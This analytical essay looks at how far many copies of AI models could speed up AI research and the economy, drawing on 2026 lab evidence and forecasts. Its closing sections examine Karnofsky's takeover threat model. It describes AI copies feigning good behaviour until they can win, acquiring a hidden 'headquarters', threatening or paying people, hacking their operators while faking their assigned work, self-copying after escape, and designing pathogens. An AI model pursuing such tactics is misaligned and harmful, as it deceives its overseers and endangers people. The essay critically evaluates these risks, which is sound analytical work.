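Suppose the number of chips is fixed, AI does all the research, and doubling software efficiency doubles the number of copies. If r is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much work as the one before. Twice as many copies do the work, so it takes the same time. If r is 2, the next doubling takes only 1.41 times as much work, and the larger workforce finishes it in 71% of the time. If r is 0.5, it takes four times as much work and therefore twice as long. In general:

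time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r − 1)

The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| Returns (r) | Months for each of the first four doublings | Software efficiency after three years |
|---:|---|---:|
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | × 4 |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | × 8 |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | × 68 |

With r at 2, the formula gives infinite efficiency after 41 months, so it must stop applying before then. With r at 0.5, research continues but the feedback loop weakens, and efficiency rises by the same amount each year instead of by the same percentage.

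Researchers usually estimate r by comparing past growth in the quality of algorithms with growth in research inputs, as Trammell explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). If quality has grown faster, r is above 1. For example, if research inputs double and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, r is about 1.6. If algorithms become only 1.5 times as efficient, r is about 0.6 and the feedback loop fades.

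Current data can't rule out errors of that size. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change estimates of software progress nearly tenfold. It adds that much of the measured progress may come from better data, or from a few innovations that help more as training runs grow. Copies working on a fixed number of chips would gain less from such innovations.

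### Copies compete with experiments

Researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests run on the same kinds of chip as the copies do. One simple formula for this comes from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives it as:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

With a hundred times as much labour and the same compute for experiments, progress would be 12.6 times as fast. If running the extra workers took half the chips from experiments, progress would be 9.2 times as fast.

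Limited capacity for experiments also weakens the feedback loop. When software efficiency doubles, the number of copies doubles, but the number of chips for experiments doesn't. By Greenblatt's formula, research effort rises only 1.46-fold. With r at 2, each doubling of efficiency would take just 3% less time than the last, instead of 29% less. With r below about 1.8, each doubling would take longer than the last.

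More efficient software can also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a lab can train a test model of a given quality with half the compute, it can run twice as many tests on the same chips, which would restore the full 29%. But tests on small models don't always predict how large ones will behave, so a lab may need larger experiments as its models grow. More capable copies could also learn more from the same chips by choosing better experiments, a skill that AI forecasters call research taste.

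Forecasters disagree sharply about how to divide the chips between copies and experiments. If AI did all the labour, Greenblatt's formula would give 55% of the research chips to copies and 45% to experiments. Dean's split for the end of 2027 gives 6% of compute to AI researchers and 35% to experiments. That split would be best only if labour's exponent were about 0.15, which would mean that a hundred times as much labour only doubled the speed of progress.

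### Dividing research among millions of workers

A formula like Greenblatt's allows progress to become arbitrarily fast if there are enough workers. Trammell, who heads Epoch AI's economics research, considers this implausible. He gives the example of engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could double it in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

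Trammell therefore adds to the standard model an input he calls parallelization technology. It includes anything that helps researchers divide work, coordinate it and combine the results, such as Anthropic's software for teams of AI agents. Useful research effort at any time is limited by the number of workers or the number this technology can keep productively occupied, whichever is smaller.

If the technology improves at least as fast as the workforce grows, the usual model still holds. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than AI technology as a whole, progress still explodes, but later. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it.

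In the example with r at 2, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.41 times as much work as the last. If the number of usefully employed copies grows only 1.6-fold with each doubling, each doubling takes 12% less time than the last, instead of 29% less. If the number grows only 1.41-fold, every doubling takes the same time, however many spare copies the chips could run.

A lab can't get around the problem by running every possible experiment at once. Trammell points out that even if each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model were a single bit, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible versions, far too many to store. Many experiments also have steps that must wait for earlier ones. More chips let a lab run more experiments side by side, but only faster chips or better methods make each one finish sooner.

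Coordination may be much easier for AI than for people. New copies can start with the same knowledge as existing ones, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. He also thinks a shortage of researchers has usually limited progress more than the difficulty of dividing up the work, so there is little historical evidence about how far the work can be divided.

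To measure this limit, Trammell suggests giving ever larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT training, for a fixed period. Researchers could then see how many agents can work on it before additional ones mostly duplicate each other's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number. His argument is a good reason to doubt forecasts that multiply progress by the number of copies, but until someone runs this test, we won't know whether the useful limit is closer to a thousand copies or a hundred million.

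### Copies that think alike

Hanson's worry about families of uploads that all think alike also applies to research. Suppose a lab has 1,000 promising ideas and 1,000 copies, and each copy picks an idea at random. On average they will try 632 different ideas, because some copies will pick the same one. If a shared bias limits the copies to 100 of the ideas, they will try at most 100, however many copies the lab runs.

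A manager could prevent most of this duplication by assigning the ideas, but only if someone has already listed them. A shared blind spot is harder to fix because none of the copies would suggest the missing ideas. Trammell considers the similarity of today's copies a severe limitation. He says a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein working with one Bohr.

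He expects the problem to shrink because developers can change a neural network far more easily than anyone can change a brain. A lab could eventually build a team with more varied ways of thinking than a human team by training copies differently or letting them learn from different experience. Simply starting more sessions wouldn't produce that variety, which would take additional work and compute.

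### Fewer, faster copies

A lab can also use its chips to run fewer copies at higher speed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses the term "serial labor acceleration" for the benefit of speed. A fourfold acceleration means that AI helps a company as much as if its technical staff worked four times as fast. This is worth more than a staff four times as large, because one fast researcher doesn't have to explain the project to three others or wait for their results.

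However, faster copies each need more compute, so fewer can run at once. In the SemiAnalysis test described earlier, making each session about ten times as fast cut the number of sessions about 300-fold. At that ratio, a lab that could run a million slow copies could run only about 3,300 fast ones. Which option is better depends on how well the work can be divided among copies. If doubling the number of copies raises research output by less than about a third, the 3,300 fast copies will accomplish more than the million slow ones.

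Faster copies can't speed up the experiments themselves. A copy that plans a two-day training run in a minute still has to wait two days for the result, although it can work on something else in the meantime. Fast copies are therefore most valuable for long chains of reasoning and programming, and a lab will probably want many slower copies for work such as checking code.

### Evidence from the labs in 2026

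CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report on an expert workshop, describes two common views of AI's growing role in research. Some observers expect full automation and expect progress to accelerate rapidly, while others see an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant speed-up in Google DeepMind's progress. Its models' scores on an internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the lab credited to more compute and organisational investment. AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

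On November 29, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here means AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug their successors. His statement can still be consistent with the October report, because the report measures whether progress has sped up, while he was describing what contributes to it. If ideas are getting harder to find, a lab may need increasing help from AI just to maintain a steady pace. The more frequent releases don't show that progress has sped up, since a lab can release models more often without improving them faster.

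The evidence of a speed-up is stronger at Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

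The result depends on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other labs' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its researchers found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80%.

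The AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario, used METR's report to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put the figure at 1.7 times the historical rate. Attributing 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9 to AI gives the same figure. The estimate is therefore an interpretation of METR's result and doesn't independently confirm it.

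A 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, considers a doubling of progress. Effective compute grows through better software and more training compute. If the two contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If software contributes two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast.

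Cotra allows for a speed-up of 2 to 3 times. She then assumes that labour and experiments matter equally in software research, so labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4-fold to 9-fold. Because faster progress also uses up easy ideas faster, she suggests that the labour uplift by now may be around 10-fold. Anthropic staff informally reported about 12-fold. She stresses that a 10-fold uplift is like every researcher working ten times as fast, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved it by hiring any number of people.

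Even so, a tenfold uplift is small compared with the number of copies Anthropic could run. At the rate Li estimated for frontier models, a tenth of the company's chips at the end of 2025 could have run roughly 50,000 to 240,000 agents, several times the combined staff of all the frontier labs. If each had been as useful as a researcher, the uplift would probably have been much larger. The number of copies therefore seems less likely to be the main limit on AI research today than the copies' abilities, the supply of chips for experiments or the difficulty of dividing the work.

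Tadepalli disputes how much of the acceleration AI caused. He argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments, and some of the acceleration then comes from those chips. He concludes that AI therefore caused less than half of it. By Greenblatt's formula, when labour and R&D compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying METR's 80% by 55% gives 44%.

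METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but a lab can increase its compute for experiments without using more for training runs. Tadepalli's argument still needs evidence that Anthropic's research compute grew faster than before. Anthropic's total compute spending had already been growing about fourfold a year since 2023, and continued growth at that rate can't explain the acceleration. If Anthropic added research chips because AI had made them more useful, some of the resulting progress would also be indirectly due to AI.

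Forecasters reacted strongly to METR's findings. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15-fold to 1.3-fold in 2026. Even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI by November. Lifland and colleagues now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

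That forecast requires the loop to keep strengthening. METR found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of possible bottlenecks. Cotra's reasoning suggests that AI's contribution has to keep rising just to hold progress at twice its former pace, because the human workforce is growing at about its old rate while the difficulty of finding new ideas is rising faster than before.

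## What many copies could mean for the economy and for human control

A developer that doubles its compute can run twice as many copies of its model and can also train a better model to copy. Epoch AI concludes from this that an economy of AI workers could grow faster and faster. Karnofsky warns that AIs no cleverer than people could overpower humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together.

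### More copies of a better model

Epoch AI's argument has two assumptions. T is the compute spent on training a model and I is the compute spent on running it. The first assumption is that doubling I doubles output, because twice as many copies do twice as much work. The second is that a developer can trade one kind of compute for the other. If it cuts T by a factor of x, it can keep output the same by raising I by a factor of x^c. Together they give:

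output ∝ I × T^c

Epoch AI thinks c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. Its example starts with 10²⁶ FLOP each for training and inference.

| Change | Training (10²⁶ FLOP) | Inference (10²⁶ FLOP) | Output |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Run twice as many copies | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Train with twice the compute | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Do both | 2 | 2 | 4 |

In the last row, twice the total compute produces four times the output. Economists call this increasing returns to scale. Human economies can have increasing returns too, because a larger population includes more researchers, whose discoveries make everyone more productive. AI developers can also copy a trained worker, which gives them a source of increasing returns that human economies lack.

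The gain depends heavily on c. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that overtraining with 16 times the training compute cuts inference compute fivefold, which makes c about 0.58. Doubling all compute would then triple output.

The formula also measures inference compute rather than the number of copies. Under the square-root rule, a model trained with twice the compute is 1.41 times as large, so twice the inference compute runs only 1.41 times as many copies. For total output to quadruple, each copy has to produce 2.8 times as much, so most of the extra output comes from better copies.

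Epoch AI assumes that prices stay the same. If doubling compute quadruples output, but the extra output halves the price, revenue only doubles. Customers would then benefit from the increasing returns, but the developer would earn no more per chip.

The trade between training and inference also usually works over only a few factors of ten, though Epoch AI shows that this range is enough if a developer keeps the two in reasonable proportion as both grow. With c at 1, each doubling of compute halves the compute needed per unit of output. This can't go on forever, because at some point more training stops improving the model at a given task. Epoch AI therefore claims increasing returns only for some number of doublings.

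Epoch AI imagines an economy in which AI makes the chips it runs on. Half the chips train models and half run them, all output goes into making more chips, and no chip ever wears out. With c at 1, if the first doubling of the chip stock takes a year, the next three take about 7.4, 5.0 and 3.4 months. Epoch AI says growth accelerates because training compute doubles whenever the number of chips does. In its own equations, training compute increases by less, settling at about 1.41-fold per doubling of the chip stock, so growth speeds up less sharply than it would if training compute doubled. A bigger weakness is that real chip production also needs factories, machines and raw materials, which more copies can't supply by themselves.

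### What the planned hardware would have to earn

Developers will keep buying chips only if someone pays for the work AI agents do on them. Li and Bye calculated that agents could bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year on the chips they expect manufacturers to produce from 2025 through 2027. They assumed that only 20% of the compute earns money and that developers charge current API prices, the rates for software that calls a model directly.

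Leading developers' revenue has recently grown about fivefold a year. If that continues, revenue will reach an annual rate of about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, which is only a fifth to two fifths of the calculated revenue. At current prices, $1 trillion in annual sales would use 4–8% of the compute.

The calculation probably uses Epoch AI's estimate of 30 million to 60 million agents for Claude Fable 5, because the two ranges match closely. A fifth of those agents would each have to earn about $440,000 a year, or $50 an hour, 24 hours a day. That is a plausible price for an hour of good professional work, but customers would need enough work of that value to occupy 6 million to 12 million agents all year.

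The assumption about prices is the easiest to challenge. Duane McMullen pointed out in a comment on the article that API prices have been halving every quarter. Roodman found that the price of a fixed level of performance fell 13-fold per year. If the price of an agent's work fell that much in a year, the same agents would earn only $200 billion to $410 billion.

But part of that price decline comes from more efficient models, which let the same chips run more agents. If efficiency accounts for all of the 4.9-fold decline that isn't due to better chips, the fleet could run 4.9 times as many agents, and revenue would fall only to about $1 trillion to $2 trillion. The lower end matches the current trend, but developers would need customers for almost five times as much work.

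Developers can also avoid some of the decline in prices by selling better models. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Price of Progress* that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has required more expensive models. Customers may keep paying high prices for the best model available, even as last year's performance becomes cheap.

Lower prices also create demand. Epoch AI gives the example of an AI that could build a web interface for a complex economic model at a cost of $50,000. If the cost fell tenfold a year, it would be $500 two years later. Few people would buy the interface for $50,000, but many more might for $500. Total spending would rise only if sales grew by a larger factor than the price fell.

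### A shortage or a glut

In May 2026, Epoch AI warned of a shortage of compute, five months before Li and Bye asked whether there would be enough work. It estimated that the number of tokens the world's chips can generate grows about 3.4-fold a year for a fixed model and session length. Demand appeared to be growing about tenfold a year, both at Google and across all providers. Li later found that capacity for agent workloads grows 4.6-fold a year, which is still less than half the growth in demand.

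AI companies also showed signs of a compute shortage that spring. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic's subscribers used up their allowances faster at peak hours, and that the company stopped some outside tools from using flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI began closing Sora, its video service, while the number of developers using its coding assistant each week rose to four million.

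How soon a shortage arrives depends on the current gap between demand and capacity, as well as on how fast each grows. By one estimate, all providers together process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. If that includes eight input tokens for each output token, providers were generating about 560 million output tokens a second. Epoch AI estimated that capacity in late 2025 was 20 billion a second for short requests to a model like Kimi K2.6. At the growth rates above, demand would take about three years to catch up. It would take less time if developers reserved half the chips for research or served much larger models.

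The case for an early shortage is stronger for agents with long sessions, for which Epoch AI estimated capacity at only 500 million output tokens a second. To estimate potential demand, it supposed that every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as engineers at Meta or Apple. Of about 30 million engineers worldwide, 47% said in 2025 that they used AI every day. At that level of use, these daily users would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second.

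Both sides of this comparison probably exaggerate the shortage. The capacity figure does not include the savings from agents reusing parts of each long prompt from a cache. The top of the demand range is based on reports that some Apple engineers may spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which is a limit rather than their average use. If 14 million engineers spent that much on 230 days a year, the annual bill would be almost $1 trillion, about as much as the leading developers would earn from all their customers at the end of 2027 if the current trend continues.

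Later price data also fits poorly with a general shortage. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports figures from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. The average price American businesses paid per million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents in September. The share of their use that went to frontier models fell from about 53% in early August to 45% in September. The top 1% of spenders, who account for about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue, cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August.

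Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, attributes the lower average price to price cuts and to customers choosing cheaper models. The shift to cheaper models is consistent with Epoch AI's warning that a shortage would push everyday users towards smaller models. But Epoch AI also expected large models to become more expensive, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic both cut prices that summer. Even with the 41% fall in price, businesses' total spending rose if they bought more than 1.7 times as many tokens.

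A shortage and a glut are both possible because one analysis forecasts use and the other forecasts revenue. If the average price per token halves each year, token use can grow tenfold a year while revenue grows fivefold. Developers could therefore run out of chips for long agent sessions at today's prices and still earn far less than $2.6 trillion. The revenue forecast is more doubtful than the forecast of heavy use, because it requires customers to buy much more and keep paying the same price.

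### Work that copies can't take over

The best current models still can't do many whole jobs. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* describes a November 2026 test of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. An earlier test found that frontier models were reliable on well-defined tasks but failed at open-ended parts of the work. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion about research, though it calls its findings tentative and acknowledges that its authors are known for taking a side in the debate.

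A developer can't fix this by running more copies, but its next model might. The chips in Li and Bye's forecast will also run models that don't exist yet, so a 2026 test is better evidence about today's demand than about demand at the end of 2027.

Adoption could be slow even where the models are good enough. The businesses in Ramp's top 1% spend about $7,200 per employee a month on AI, or $86,400 a year. For developers to bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion, employers would have to spend at that rate on 30 million to 61 million people. Even the $1 trillion trend would require nearly 12 million. Li and Bye cite an estimate of 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. Many of the customers would be in other countries, and some would be replacing employees instead of equipping them. Still, ordinary companies would have to use AI about as heavily as today's most extreme users within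 little more than a year.

Use can grow that fast under the right conditions. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at API prices, has recently been doubling about every month. Those researchers know the tools well and probably don't pay for them out of a department's budget. Elsewhere, Kharazian says, companies are choosing default settings that steer employees away from frontier models.

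Physical work limits demand in a different way. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) considers a future in which robots can do most manual tasks. Billions of people do physical work, so the market for these robots would be enormous, but factories would first have to build them. Until then, copies can speed up only the part of a project that happens on a computer. If a new drug takes one year of design and nine years of laboratory work and trials, it would still take nine years even if unlimited copies could design it instantly.

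The same limit applies to the economy as a whole. *Counting AGIs* compares 100 million AGIs, each as productive as a typical American worker, to a doubling of the US workforce. The US had 135 million full-time workers in 2024, so the increase would be 74%, and output would rise by less than that if the new workers had to share existing buildings and machines. In a standard growth model in which labour accounts for 60% of output, 74% more workers raise output by about 39%, which would still be a very large change.

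### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Earlier writers, including Bostrom, worried about a single AI with far more than human abilities, able to invent new weapons or manipulate anyone. In his Cold Takes post, Karnofsky argues that AIs with roughly human abilities would be dangerous enough. His argument has five steps:

1. A developer builds an AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can do remotely from a computer.
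2. The computing power that trained it can run several hundred million copies for about a year.
3. The copies earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to use it more efficiently, until there are billions of them.
4. The copies want to take power from humanity, and they coordinate to do it.
5. They gain control of enough servers and other property that people can't shut them all down.

Karnofsky concludes that such a population could kill, enslave or contain everyone. He compares it to a huge and growing number of highly skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. They could hire people on Earth, operate machines remotely, trade on markets and design weapons.

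Only the second and third steps are about the number of copies. For the fourth, Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AIs that coordinate against them, and he leaves the reasons for later posts. In an overview of his writing on AI at Cold Takes, he says that AI systems might reliably behave as intended if people are careful or lucky. His conclusion therefore depends on people building AIs that coordinate against them, and a large number of copies doesn't make that more likely.

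The numbers are also less certain than the post suggests. Karnofsky starts with an AI population equal to 5–10% of the world's roughly 5 billion working-age people. But if the first human-level AI follows the Chinchilla rule, the training compute he assumes could run only about 17 million copies for a year. Working day and night, they would put in as many hours as about 71 million full-time workers, or under 2% of the working-age population. The copies would not rival humanity in number, but there would still be over five times as many of them as people in the US armed forces, including reserves.

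The argument therefore depends mostly on the third step. Epoch AI estimates that all the chips from 2025 through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents with frontier models. Reaching billions would take models that need much less compute to run, or several more years of chip production. It would also take customers, since Karnofsky expects people to create most of the copies for profit. If demand for AI labour is lower than expected, fewer copies will be running and they will have less access to money and machines.

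### Switching off the chips

People own the chips and could cut the power. Karnofsky agrees that this would make things harder for the copies but doesn't find it very reassuring. He expects them to behave well until they have a real chance of winning, as rebels often do before a revolution. People would see some warning signs, such as individual AIs caught stealing or lying, but he doubts these would stop the world from using AI.

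Meanwhile, the copies would look for what he calls an "AI headquarters", a place where they could run servers without interference. They might persuade, pay or threaten people to rent one for them, or make a deal with a government. They might also break into the systems of the company that runs them and make it look as if they were doing their assigned work.

A headquarters could hold far fewer copies than Karnofsky suggests when he describes a huge population in a relatively small space, perhaps underground. At the rates Epoch AI's figures imply for frontier models, xAI's Colossus 1 data centre could run between 120,000 and 600,000 agents. Even at the higher figure, running 100 million would take more than 160 such data centres, too many to hide. Better chips and more efficient models would reduce that number, but a population large enough to rival humanity would still have to run mostly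 in data centres that people know about and believe they control. Deceiving the data centres' owners is therefore a much more serious possibility than hiding from them.

Large numbers could also protect the copies from being switched off. If a country's hospitals, banks and power companies relied on AI, switching it off would cause serious harm, so people might hesitate even if they were able to do it and suspected a problem.

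Karnofsky thinks running fewer copies wouldn't remove the danger. If people restricted human-level AI to a tiny share of the world's chips, one AI that escaped could break into other servers, copy itself and rent more hardware through human allies. He quotes Shulman, who describes this situation as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." The danger in this case depends on how many copies could run, even if few are running now. The escaped AI would still have to take the chips from their existing users or outbid them, and people might notice a sudden rise in demand for computing power.

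### Whether the copies would act together

Copies of the same model may not share aims in the way the fourth step requires. One copy may be working for a bank and another for the bank's competitor, each with its own instructions. Even if every copy were selfish, each might want money or computing power for itself, which would make them rivals. Karnofsky doesn't discuss this possibility. His only point about coordination is that AIs would have many ways to communicate, such as opening email accounts, which doesn't explain why they would want to cooperate.

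Copying does, however, make it more likely that many workers share a hidden aim. If a company hires 1,000 people and 1% are dishonest, those 10 may never find each other. If it runs 1,000 copies of a model that training has left with a hidden aim, nearly all of them may have it. The chance that something has gone wrong may be no higher than for a single copy, but the consequences would be much larger.

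Other AIs might also oppose the copies. Companies and governments will have different models, and loyal ones could guard computer systems and look for signs of a plot. Karnofsky accepts that a balance of power is a reasonable reply to many frightening stories about AI. He thinks it fails here because he assumes that AIs everywhere would side with each other against people, so only their total number matters. But if some stay loyal, the total matters little. An escaped model running on 1% of the world's chips would be heavily outnumbered by loyal AIs on the rest, so the argument from numbers would favour humans.

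But in the discussion of *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, one participant points out that a safe first AGI is not enough. Every later AGI must also be safe, or the existing ones must be able to stop it. Whether they can depends on whether people can trust the first AGIs with the job and whether attack is easier than defence. If a small group of copies could design a pathogen faster than a much larger loyal group could develop and distribute a vaccine, being outnumbered wouldn't stop the small group.
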